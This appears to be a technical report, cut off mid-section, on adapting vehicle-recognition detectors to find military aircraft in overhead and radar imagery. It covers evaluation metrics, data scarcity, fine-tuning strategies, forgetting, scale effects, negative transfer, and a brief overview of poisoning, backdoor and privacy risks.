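# Transfer learning from vehicle recognition to military aircraft detection: benefits and security costs

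## Background: image detectors, scarce military data and model reuse

Transfer learning is a way to build a machine learning model when data for the task are scarce. Developers take a base model, which has already learned from one large dataset, and train it further on a smaller, related dataset to produce a fine-tuned model. (Many papers call the base model the "pretrained model" or "teacher" and the fine-tuned model the "student".) For example, developers could adapt a vehicle recognition model to detect military aircraft in images taken from above. Labelled vehicle images exist in the millions, while labelled images of military aircraft are few and often secret, so starting from the vehicle model can save a good deal of work. It also creates security risks, because the fine-tuned model keeps much of what the base model learned, including its faults, and outsiders may have built the base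 model or may have a copy of it.

### How an image network learns

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers. Layers of arithmetic transform those numbers, and the last layer gives a score for each class, such as "car" or "bus". The constants in this arithmetic are the network's weights, or parameters. These networks are usually trained by supervised learning, in which every training image has a label giving the correct answer. A formula called the loss expresses the gap between the network's scores and the label as a single number. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.2 produces a loss of 1.61 and a probability of 0.8 produces a loss of 0.22. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight slightly in the direction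 that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of images.

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, cautions that training does not separate the patterns developers want from those they don't. If every bomber in the training images stands on concrete, the detector learns to treat concrete as evidence of a bomber.

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector finds each object, draws a box around it and names its class. For a satellite image of an airfield with thirty parked aircraft, a classifier returns a single label, whereas a detector should return thirty boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Often a detector or an analyst crops out each aircraft, and a classifier then names its type. Accuracy on these crops doesn't measure how many aircraft the detector missed.

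### How average precision works

A classifier is easy to score by its share of right answers. A detector is harder to score because it can miss an aircraft, mistake a fuel truck for one, or find an aircraft but draw the box around it badly. Average precision (AP) combines these failures into one number from 0 to 100.

The calculation starts with the intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted box and a true box, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an aircraft fills a square 40 pixels wide, and the predicted box is the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This box passes under PASCAL VOC, an older public benchmark that accepts a box when the IoU exceeds 0.5. The same 10-pixel error on an aircraft 20 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.33, and the box fails. This makes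 the rule harder to meet in overhead images, which contain many small objects.

*End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out the remaining steps. One sorts the boxes for a class by confidence, highest first, and goes down the list. If several boxes land on the same aircraft, only the most confident counts as correct and the others count as false alarms. After each box one computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all real aircraft found so far. Here is an invented case with four real aircraft and five predicted boxes:

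| Box | Confidence | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | false alarm | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | false alarm | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, with the precision at each recall raised to the highest value at that recall or above. Precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because no box matches the fourth aircraft. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or an AP of about 68.8. AP also depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. If the false alarm in third place had ranked first, the AP for the same five boxes would have been 56.3.

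mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Benchmarks calculate AP differently, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains. PASCAL VOC's 2007 rules sample the curve at 11 points, which would change 68.8 to 68.2. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that is the standard test for detectors, samples 101 points and also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers therefore report both mAP50, which uses only the lenient 0.5 threshold, and mAP50:95, and scores on the two are not directly comparable. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) interpret mAP50 as mainly a test of naming the class and mAP50:95 as a test of placing the box.

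A detector with a low score may still be useful. In tests on military vehicles, reported in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) traced some of the lost points to gun barrels. The detector had found the tank, but its box left out the barrel, which the human annotators had included in the true box. AP is also unreliable for rare classes. *Localization Recall Precision* gives the example of COCO's "toaster" class, which has nine instances in the 2017 validation images. In the table above, moving only the fifth box onto the missing aircraft would raise AP from 68.8 to 90. Rare aircraft types have the same problem, so small differences between detectors on them deserve little weight.

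### Why labelled military aircraft are scarce

*Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2020), a handbook from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, gives a rule of thumb that deep networks need thousands of labelled examples per class and that developers with only tens or hundreds should consider special methods. Existing datasets easily provide enough examples of civilian vehicles. COCO has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 classes, including cars, buses and trucks. VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs, also has about 2.5 million labels, across only ten classes.

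Military images are harder to obtain, partly because of secrecy. Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO note that access to operational imagery is often restricted, and collecting new images across all the relevant viewpoints, distances and surroundings is costly or infeasible. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security wrote in 2017 that even a full dataset on one's own military is hard to obtain, and Defense One's *Don’t Neglect ‘Small-Data’ AI* repeats her remark. Governments are spending money to address the shortage. The European Union's *STORE* (2023) factsheet describes a 36-month, 23.3-million-euro project to improve image recognition and build a shared database of annotated defence images. Another obstacle is that the organisations with suitable images keep them in different forms, according to the *STORE* page of Cybernetica, an Estonian partner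 in the project. The selection that Liezenga and colleagues drew from the project's data had 3,316 video frames, and only the partners can use it.

Researchers outside such projects collect what they can from public sources, and their datasets are small. Fokkinga and colleagues had 959 web images of 15 types of military vehicle, with at most 24 per type for training. The public-source vehicle set in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has about 50 images for each of 18 classes. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of tampered training data, used 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. All three collections show ground vehicles, so they are evidence about military imagery in general but only limited evidence about aircraft.

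Labelling aircraft in satellite images takes more expertise than labelling cars in street photographs. Few people can tell a bomber from a large transport at 30 centimetres per pixel, and fewer can name the model. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) contains 14,707 labelled aircraft from satellite scenes of 112 locations, while xView, a general satellite dataset, has about a million labelled objects. For RarePlanes, a professional labelling service marked the nose, wingtips and tail of each aircraft, and the labels went through two rounds of quality control. Geospatial experts then recorded wing shape, engines, tail fins and other features, and used them to assign each aircraft one of seven roles, such as military bomber or small civil transport. The dataset has few examples of its military classes, and Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis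 of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, expected detectors to struggle with them for that reason.

Some public datasets do contain many military aircraft. MAR20, a set of overhead images, has 22,341 of them across 20 types in 3,842 images, an average of more than 1,100 per type, according to *SPMR* (2026), a paper on telling similar objects apart in such images. But only 1,331 of the images are for training, and an even spread would leave roughly 390 aircraft per type, well short of Dstl's thousands. Another public set, HRPlanesV2, has 17,814 boxes around military aircraft, about twice its number of civil ones, but *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) describes the military aircraft as a single class. There is therefore a fair amount of data for finding military aircraft in clear satellite images, but labelled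 examples of particular types, especially rare ones, under the conditions a military user would meet are still scarce.

### Borrowing from a vehicle model

Transfer learning helps because much of what a network learns is not specific to its task. According to Dstl, the common understanding is that the first layers extract general features, such as edges and textures, while the last layers are specific to the problem. A developer can therefore keep the early layers and retrain the later ones, or make small adjustments to the whole network. This can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. CSET's *Small data is also crucial for machine learning* describes researchers in Bangalore who started from a classifier of everyday photographs and trained a model to locate kidneys in ultrasound images using 45 training examples.

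Dstl's handbook also gives an example similar to this case, in which a vehicle classifier trained on images from a ground camera is transferred to overhead imagery. The labels stay the same and only the images change. Moving from vehicles to military aircraft changes the labels as well. Whether it also changes the viewpoint depends on the base model's training images, which may be photographs from the ground, drone images, satellite images or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground from radio echoes by day or night and through cloud. The meaning of "vehicle" also varies. Liezenga and colleagues included bicycles, boats and airplanes in the term when they grouped COCO's classes, but only cars, vans, trucks and buses when they trained on VisDrone.

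A domain shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, and a change of viewpoint is one of the larger ones. Most ready-made base models are trained on ground photographs, which Hurt and colleagues consider not necessarily the best start for overhead work. Liezenga and colleagues took detectors of this sort, trained them further on VisDrone's drone images, and tested them on military scenes. One mid-sized detector, RT-DETR, rose from 17.5 to 27.1 AP (at the 0.5 threshold) on images from the air and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on images from the ground. The other detectors moved in the same directions. Viewpoint was not the only difference between the two sets of images, since all the air images came from a site in France and all the ground images from a site in Norway. The objects were also people and ground vehicles, not aircraft. Even so, vehicle models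 trained on different viewpoints probably shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

*Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) describes two standard public radar datasets: MSTAR, which shows ten types of military vehicle, and SAR-Aircraft-1.0, which has 16,463 aircraft in classes such as Airbus A330 and Boeing 737. A model transferred from the first set to the second would go from military vehicles to mostly civil aircraft. Few published experiments directly test transfer from civilian vehicles to military aircraft, and much of the evidence on its benefits and risks comes from related cases.

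### Wrong outputs, leaked information and loss of service

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts them by the attacker's goal.

An integrity violation makes the model produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, such as labelling a bomber "airliner" or drawing no box around it. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger. Models also produce wrong outputs without an attacker, as with the bombers on concrete.

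A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. Membership inference tests whether an image was in the training set, and model extraction builds a close copy of a model from its outputs. Such a leak could show which aircraft a military owner had managed to photograph.

An availability failure denies users timely and reliable service, for instance through inputs that slow the model down or poisoned data that ruin its overall accuracy. Lohn noted in 2020 that availability attacks had drawn the least interest of the three.

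NIST warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pretrained models, whether they use them directly or fine-tune them. An attacker may not need access to the military system because, as Lohn points out, they could alter the public data that developers start from.

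## Adapting a vehicle model to aircraft, step by step

To adapt a vehicle detector to military aircraft, a developer copies the network, replaces the part that classifies vehicles, and trains the result on labelled aircraft images. The main decision is how much of the copied network to retrain. A model that changes very little keeps its general features but may not learn to tell aircraft types apart. Retraining the whole network can fit it better to aircraft, but it may memorise the few training images and lose those general features.

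### Copying the network and replacing the head

A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into features (numbers that represent patterns such as edges and shapes), and a head, which turns the features into class labels and boxes. Many detectors also have a "neck" between the two that combines features from different scales. The developer copies all the vehicle model's weights, then replaces the part of the head that scores "car", "van" and "bus" with a new one that has outputs for aircraft types and starts with random weights. The layers that predict boxes can sometimes stay, because an object's edges don't depend on its class, although these layers have been trained only on vehicles.

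The new head is much smaller than the backbone. ResNet-50, a common backbone, summarises an image region as 2,048 features. To score one aircraft type, the head multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Scoring twenty types therefore takes 2,048 × 20 + 20 = 40,980 parameters, about 0.2% of the network, since the backbone has over 20 million. Predicting four box coordinates from the same features would add 2,048 × 4 + 4 = 8,196.

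The training images in MAR20, a public dataset of 20 military aircraft types, contain roughly 7,700 aircraft. That is very few for training 20 million weights from scratch, but it may be enough to train a new head on features that already work.

### Training on aircraft images

Training repeats one small correction many times. For each weight w, the correction is:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the gradient (how fast the loss rises as the weight rises), and η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 0.48, while a rate of 0.001 moves it only to 0.498. Freezing a layer is the same as setting η to zero for its weights.

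A detector has to name the aircraft and also place the box, so its loss has two parts:

L = L_class + λ × L_box

The class loss can again be the negative logarithm of the correct type's probability, and the box loss can be 1 minus the IoU. Suppose the detector gives the correct type a probability of 0.8 and its box has an IoU of 0.6. The class loss is 0.22 and the box loss is 0.4, so with λ = 2 the total is 1.02. A higher λ shifts the emphasis of training from naming types to placing boxes. *An Analysis of Layer-Freezing Strategies for Enhanced Transfer Learning in YOLO Architectures* (2025), which covers a popular family of fast detectors, uses weights of 7.5 for the box loss, 0.5 for the class loss and 1.5 for a third term. The unweighted losses differ in size, so these weights don't make boxes fifteen times as important as names.

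The learning rate needs more care than when training from scratch, because the copied weights are already useful. The new head starts out random, so its first errors are large, and at a high rate the resulting corrections to the backbone could damage good features before the head has learned anything. One remedy is to train the head alone at first and then unfreeze the backbone in stages, a strategy that *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists as common. Another is to use different rates for different layers. Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, recommend the lowest rate for the general early layers and the highest for the new classifier. There is no standard value. In the YOLO experiments, the rate started at 0.01 and fell steadily to 0.0001.

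### Why early layers carry over better than late ones

The first layers mostly pick out edges and blobs of colour, which almost every photograph contains. The last layers combine these responses into patterns that best separate the training classes. A feature that responds to the slope of a windscreen may help distinguish a car from a van, but it probably won't help much in distinguishing two types of fighter.

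Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well features transfer, layer by layer. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half's classes. Accuracy barely fell when they copied one or two layers, fell a little with three, and fell clearly more with four to seven.

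Part of this loss came from splitting the network, not from the change of classes. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network, froze them, and retrained the layers above on the same classes. The network recovered its old accuracy with one or two frozen layers but not with three to six, and the loss was worst at four and five. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and retraining only the upper ones did not restore that fit. This "fragile co-adaptation" caused most of the loss in the middle of the network, while the loss in layers six and seven came mainly from features that were too specific to the old classes. A developer who freezes half of a vehicle model may therefore lose accuracy even if its features suit aircraft well.

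When the copied layers could also change during training, the drop in accuracy disappeared, and the fine-tuned networks did slightly better than networks trained only on the new classes. The features carried over less well in a harder test, where one half of the data held man-made objects and the other half natural ones. Cars and aircraft are both man-made, with hard edges and painted metal, so from the same viewpoint they are probably more alike than the two halves of that test.

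Later work found that a fine-tuned model inherits more than features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. If transfer worked only by reusing shapes, its accuracy advantage should have shrunk as the blocks got smaller. It did on photographs and clip art, but not on simple line drawings, and the pretrained networks kept learning quickly in all cases. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to "low-level statistics", meaning the overall distribution of pixel values. So fast early progress on aircraft images doesn't prove that a vehicle model's shape features are useful for detecting aircraft.

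They also compared models before and after fine-tuning. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on chest X-rays, the similarity of its features to the base model's fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last, on a scale where 1 means identical. The weights moved little: after fine-tuning on a set of ordinary photographs, they were at a distance of 165 from the base model, against 797 for a network trained from random weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same base also made similar mistakes. Liu, Long and colleagues likewise found in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) that weights stay near their starting region when the new dataset is similar to the old one.

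### Training the head, every layer or small added modules

The variant that needs the least compute freezes the backbone and trains only the layers after it. Full fine-tuning trains every layer. A compromise freezes the backbone and inserts small trainable modules into it. An adapter compresses a layer's features to a shorter list (often 64 numbers), transforms them, expands them again and adds the result to the original features. LoRA keeps a layer's weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner trainable matrices to it. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about a million weights, while two thin matrices of 1,024 × 8 and 8 × 1,024 have 16,384 in total.

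In *5%>100%*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared these variants on COCO's everyday photographs and on two sets of overhead images: DOTA, which has 15 classes including airplanes, and STAR, which has more classes and objects. The Swin-B backbone was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, not taken from a vehicle model. Mona is their own adapter, with filters of three sizes. The scores are AP and are comparable only within a column.

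| What trains, besides the neck and head | Backbone or module weights trained | COCO | DOTA | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen backbone) | 0 | 48.0 | 74.1 | 30.8 |
| Whole backbone | 89.1 million | 52.4 | 78.3 | 38.6 |
| LoRA | 3.1 million | 50.4 | 75.9 | 33.8 |
| Standard adapters | 3.2 million | 52.1 | 78.3 | 38.0 |
| Mona adapters | 4.2 million | 53.4 | 78.4 | 39.5 |

Freezing the backbone lowered the score by 4.2 points on DOTA and 7.8 on STAR, so features learned from ordinary photographs were useful for overhead images but clearly not sufficient. Adapters recovered nearly all of the loss with under 5% of the trainable backbone weights. Mona beat full fine-tuning by a negligible margin on DOTA and by less than one point on STAR. The practical advantage is storage, since an organisation with ten tasks could keep one backbone and ten small sets of modules. Adapters make the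 detector slightly slower in use. LoRA doesn't, but it scored worse on all three datasets.

The ranking changes when data are scarce. On PASCAL VOC, with about 16,000 training images and a backbone of 198 million weights, full fine-tuning reached 83.7, a frozen backbone 83.8 and Mona 87.3. Yin and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned model overfitted, meaning it memorised details of the training images that don't recur in new ones. MAR20's training set is less than a tenth of that size, so a large backbone might overfit there too.

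Drone images of vehicles provide similar evidence. *SLGNet* (2026) reports 57.2 mAP on the DroneVehicle dataset for a frozen backbone with adapters, against 53.5 for full fine-tuning, while training 12.1 million weights instead of 96.0 million. SLGNet also uses structural and language cues to guide the detector, so freezing may not account for the whole gain.

Developers can also freeze only part of the backbone. In *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025), a road-user detector scored 48.1 mAP50 with six backbone layers frozen and 45.9 with all ten frozen. Recall, the share of objects the detector found, fell much further, from 44.0% to 31.6%.

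*An Analysis of Layer-Freezing Strategies for Enhanced Transfer Learning in YOLO Architectures* found no single freezing depth that was best on all four of its datasets. One of them, Common-VALID, is fairly close to this case because it contains computer-generated aerial views with vehicles and planes, although planes are its rarest class, with 429 examples. For this dataset, the paper recommends freezing the whole backbone, but its selection rule accepts a drop of up to 1.5% in mAP50 in return for lower memory use, so this may not be the most accurate option. For a crowded dataset of electrical equipment with very uneven classes, it recommends freezing only the first four blocks. On aerial photographs of birds' nests, full fine-tuning was best, and freezing nearly everything reduced mAP50 from 62.9 to 5.5 for the smallest YOLOv10 model and from 67.6 to 29.0 for the largest.

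The size of the base model also matters. *CGEarthEye* (2025) describes a family of models trained on satellite images. Freezing the backbone for a difficult satellite classification task lowered the largest model's accuracy by a little over 2% compared with full fine-tuning, and the smallest model's by over 35%. Frozen features are therefore more likely to work well with a large base model than with the small detectors that fit on a drone.

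*The Utility of Feature Reuse* (Verenich, Velasquez and colleagues, 2020), a study involving the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested transfer learning on military equipment. It used 100 images of missile launcher vehicles, 60 of them for training. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet model worked better than training from random weights. On SqueezeNet, the smallest network, it did about as well as full fine-tuning. The task was only to tell whether a launcher was in the image, and with 20 launcher images for testing, each image accounted for five percentage points of recall. This supports retraining only the last layer as a quick first attempt, but it is weak evidence about telling twenty aircraft types apart.

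With a few thousand labelled aircraft, adapters or a backbone with only its early layers frozen seem like sensible starting points. The choice also affects security, because frozen layers keep the new model close to a base model that an attacker may have.

### Forgetting the old task

Fine-tuning can destroy a model's ability to do its original task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The updates lower the loss only on aircraft images, so they can overwrite weights the model needed to recognize cars.

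Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, measured how much accuracy networks lose on their original task after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each network, restored its original classification layer, and tested it on the old task. The losses were large even when the new task was closely related to the old one. A network with 54.7% accuracy on Places 365, a set of scene photographs, lost 24.1 percentage points after fine-tuning on indoor scenes, and an ImageNet network with 76.7% accuracy lost 14.1 points after fine-tuning on dog breeds.

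Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Developers commonly add a penalty called weight decay to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. Li and colleagues pull the copied weights towards their values in the base model instead, and only the new head's weights towards zero:

penalty = (α/2) × Σ(w − w⁰)² + (β/2) × Σv²

Here w is a copied weight, w⁰ is its starting value, v is a weight in the new head, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. Suppose a copied weight starts at 0.50 and training moves it to 0.60. Weight decay pulls it towards zero with a force of 0.60 × α, even though 0.50 was a good value. The new penalty pulls it back towards 0.50 with a force of 0.10 × α. Setting α to zero removes this pull, while a very large α almost freezes the copied weights.

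With this penalty, the drop in accuracy on the old tasks shrank from 24.1 to 5.3 points in one case and from 14.1 to 4.7 in another. Accuracy on the new tasks rose, from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds and from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes. The gains were larger when there were fewer training images, which is encouraging for military aircraft, although the models tested classified ordinary photographs. Freezing some early layers also improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but no choice of frozen layers did better than the penalty alone. With the penalty, developers don't have to search for the best depth to freeze, though they still have to choose α.

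Forgetting matters if an air force wants the adapted model to find fuel trucks as well as aircraft. The developer then has to keep the truck class in the new head and include labelled trucks in the new training images. Forgetting may also make a model less reliable on unfamiliar images. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) tested 14 satellite image models on different bands, the ranges of wavelength that a sensor records. Full fine-tuning beat a frozen backbone for every model when the test images included the bands used in fine-tuning. When the test images had none of those bands, freezing the backbone worked better for five of the 14, and the paper suggests forgetting as a possible reason.

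Added modules mostly avoid the problem because, if the backbone stays frozen, removing them and restoring the old head gives back the original vehicle model exactly. Keeping the old skill while the modules are active is harder, but in *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a network with a frozen backbone kept its accuracy on images while an added part learned to process 3D point clouds.

### Cars, fighters and bombers at different scales

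The ground sample distance is the distance on the ground between neighbouring pixels. At 0.3 metres, a 4.5-metre car spans 15 pixels, a 15-metre fighter 50 and a 48-metre bomber 160. A detector trained on cars therefore has to find objects up to about eleven times as long.

Object size matters because a detector computes features on grids coarser than the image. On a grid with one cell for every 8 pixels, the car spans about two cells, the fighter six and the bomber twenty. With one cell for every 32 pixels, the car spans half a cell and the bomber five. A detector trained on cars has relied mainly on its finer grids. Its coarser grids have handled buses and trucks, but a 12-metre bus spans only 40 pixels, so they have probably been trained on few objects as large as a bomber.

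Shrinking the images helps only partly. At 0.9 metres per pixel, a fighter spans 17 pixels, close to the car's original 15, but a bomber still spans 53. Bringing the bomber down to 15 pixels would take 3.2 metres per pixel, which would leave the fighter less than five pixels long. Shrinking also removes the details that separate one type from another. It is usually better to train on aircraft at several scales and leave the layers that combine scales unfrozen. The YOLO experiments on Common-VALID support this. One detector scored 88.1 mAP50 with the nine backbone blocks frozen. Freezing one more block, which pools features over areas of different sizes, reduced the score to 79.4.

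Very small objects are a separate problem, because the image may not contain enough information to identify them. In *On Learning Vehicle Detection in Satellite Video*, Pflugfelder, Weissenfeld and Wagner (2020) shrank aerial images until a typical vehicle went from 18 × 9 pixels to 3.6 × 1.8. On single frames from three areas, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77–0.82 to 0.20–0.37. With five consecutive frames, it recovered to 0.70–0.79 because the network could use the vehicles' movement, so this would not help with parked aircraft.

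A fine-tuned model can also meet a new scale after training, for example when a different satellite supplies the images. The fighter that spans 50 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel spans only 30 in the Airbus aircraft dataset, which *FLIGHTSCOPE* (El Ghazouali, Venturini and colleagues, 2024) lists at about 0.5 metres per pixel. It isn't clear whether freezing the backbone helps here. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) tested satellite scene classifiers at reduced resolutions. At a quarter of the original resolution, the frozen backbone did better on one dataset (66.5% against 47.4%) and full fine-tuning did better on another (84.3% against 75.7%).

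### Testing on held-out scenes

Developers should split their images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and which layers to freeze, and a final test set. They should split them by scene or location, not by image. Satellite images are so large that developers cut them into tiles, and neighbouring tiles may show the same apron, the same shadows or even two halves of the same bomber. If one tile is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, a model can score well by memorising the airfield. RarePlanes covers 112 locations, so a developer could reserve twenty of them solely for testing.

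Published tests don't always separate images this strictly. Pflugfelder and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on aerial images, then fine-tuned it on one rectangle of a satellite video of Las Vegas and tested it on another. Its F1 score was 0.84, about equal to the best earlier method's 0.83. The rectangles don't overlap, but they come from the same video, with the same light and camera, so the result shows little about how the detector would perform over another city.

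The bird's-nest images in *An Analysis of Layer-Freezing Strategies for Enhanced Transfer Learning in YOLO Architectures* had a more serious problem. Of the 400 validation images, 359 were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered versions of training photographs. Training stopped when validation results no longer improved, so a model that was memorising the photographs could have kept training too long. The same mistake is easy to make with military aircraft, because developers with few images tend to make many altered copies of each.

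### When transfer does harm

Negative transfer occurs when a fine-tuned model performs worse than the same network trained from random weights on the new images alone. Huang and colleagues found clear cases when classifying three types of ship in radar images, using 300 images for training and 346 for testing. They copied layers from other models, froze them and trained the remaining layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a network with five convolutional layers, which scored 84.4 when trained from random weights.

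| Source of the frozen layers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Radar images of military vehicles | 90.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 85.1 |

The first layer trained on ordinary photographs helped even with radar images. Freezing all five layers trained on photographs made the network perform worse than starting from random weights, by about 23 ships out of 346. Layers trained on military vehicles never hurt this network's performance, though with all five frozen the advantage was only two or three ships.

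However, a related source is not always enough. When Huang and colleagues repeated the military vehicle test with a much smaller network, freezing copied layers reduced accuracy at every depth, from 87.6% to as low as 82.1%. They concluded that the larger networks had learned more general features. All of these tests froze the copied layers, so they probably overstate the harm a developer would see after fine-tuning the whole network.

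An intermediate dataset can make a base model more useful when the model was trained on data unlike the target data. A network trained only to reconstruct unlabelled radar scenes classified 78.2% of ships correctly with four layers frozen. Training it on military vehicles before ships raised this to 89.0%. By analogy, a developer with a model of vehicles seen from the ground could train it on overhead vehicles before moving to aircraft. The extra step doesn't always help. With an ImageNet model and all five layers frozen, adding the military vehicles lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 72.8%.

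A base model can also be too narrow. *FROST* (2026) compared two versions of the same backbone family, one trained on general images and one on satellite images, in a method that outlines objects in overhead images from a single labelled example. The satellite version did worse at both model sizes, which the paper attributes to the wider range of features the other version had learned from general images. The method doesn't fine-tune the backbone, so the result may not hold for an adapted detector. Still, a model trained only on vehicles is narrower than one trained on everyday photographs, and it isn't necessarily the better start for aircraft. Liu and colleagues found that successful transfer depends on the similarity of the labels as well as the images, and a model trained to ignore everything except vehicles may treat parked aircraft as background.

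A developer with enough labelled aircraft may not need a base model. El Ghazouali and colleagues trained several detectors from scratch on the 2,120 large images of HRPlanesV2 and got good results for detecting aircraft in general, with YOLOv5 performing best. But rare military types have far fewer examples. A developer who suspects negative transfer can train two comparison models, one from random weights and one from a general photograph model, and test them alongside the vehicle-based model on the same held-out airfields.

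## How much the borrowed training helps

Borrowed training helps most when there are very few labelled images, and it helps more with finding objects than with identifying their exact type. Most of the evidence comes from ground vehicles. The test closest to vehicle-to-aircraft transfer uses radar images and measures only classification. The most realistic military test uses detectors but covers only people and ground vehicles.

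### From civilian vehicles to aircraft in radar images

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *ATRNet-STAR*, using a new dataset of the same name. It has 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and special-purpose trucks. That count includes two processed versions of most views. A drone-mounted radar imaged the vehicles at four downward angles in five settings (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil). MSTAR, the older standard dataset, dates from the 1990s and has 14,557 images, mostly of military vehicles on grass.

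The team trained several networks to tell the 40 vehicle types apart, using 68,091 images. They then fine-tuned these networks on three other radar datasets, which covered vehicles, aircraft and ships, using only five labelled images per class. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks starting from ImageNet weights instead. Starting from the vehicle weights improved recognition of vehicles and aircraft but made no clear difference for ships.

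Since the comparison was with ImageNet rather than random weights, the networks must have learned something from the vehicle images that ordinary photographs don't provide. It could be familiarity with radar images, which are grainy and look quite unlike photographs, or with vehicle-like objects in particular. If familiarity with radar were enough, ship recognition should have improved too, so the result suggests that the gain came from something vehicles and aircraft share. Liu and colleagues point out that both are targets on land, which could mean they have similar shapes or similar surroundings. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

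The aircraft in the test were probably civil. Liu and colleagues list two public collections of real radar images of aircraft. SAR-ACD has 3,032 satellite images of six civil types at three airports, and the other has only 144 images of two aircraft. With six types, five images per class would make a training set of thirty, and the result could depend a good deal on which thirty were chosen. The test also used images cropped to a single object, so it doesn't show how many aircraft a detector would miss in a full scene. Aircraft are hard to recognize in radar images because their smooth surfaces produce less distinctive reflections than vehicles or ships do, but training on vehicles first still helped.

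### From civilian to military vehicles

The same civilian images also help with military vehicles. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2025) started from DINOv2, a general image model trained on unlabelled web photographs. Inkawhich trained one version further on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images, including many ships and some simulated vehicles, and another on the same images plus about 68,000 from ATRNet-STAR, without their labels.

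Inkawhich then froze both versions and gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features. This method, called nearest neighbour, involves no further training, so its accuracy mostly reflects the quality of the features. The three tests below all use the same ten vehicle types from MSTAR, and the scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Without ATRNet-STAR images | With ATRNet-STAR images |
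|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle differs by 2° between training and test | 96.5 | 98.9 |
| Viewing angle differs by 13° | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Simulated images for training, real images for the test | 59.5 | 72.9 |

The gain was largest in the hardest test. That test is realistic because a military may have computer models of a rival's equipment but few real radar images of it. Part of the gain remained after fine-tuning. With LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model, the borrowed training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 79.3% in the third test, but only from 95.7% to 96.5% in the second.

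The added images made the radar collection about 60% larger, so some of the improvement may come from having more radar data of any kind. A control with 68,000 extra ship images would have settled this. Still, the improvement and the aircraft result together are fairly good evidence that training on civilian vehicles helps with military recognition in radar.

### Civilian detectors on military footage

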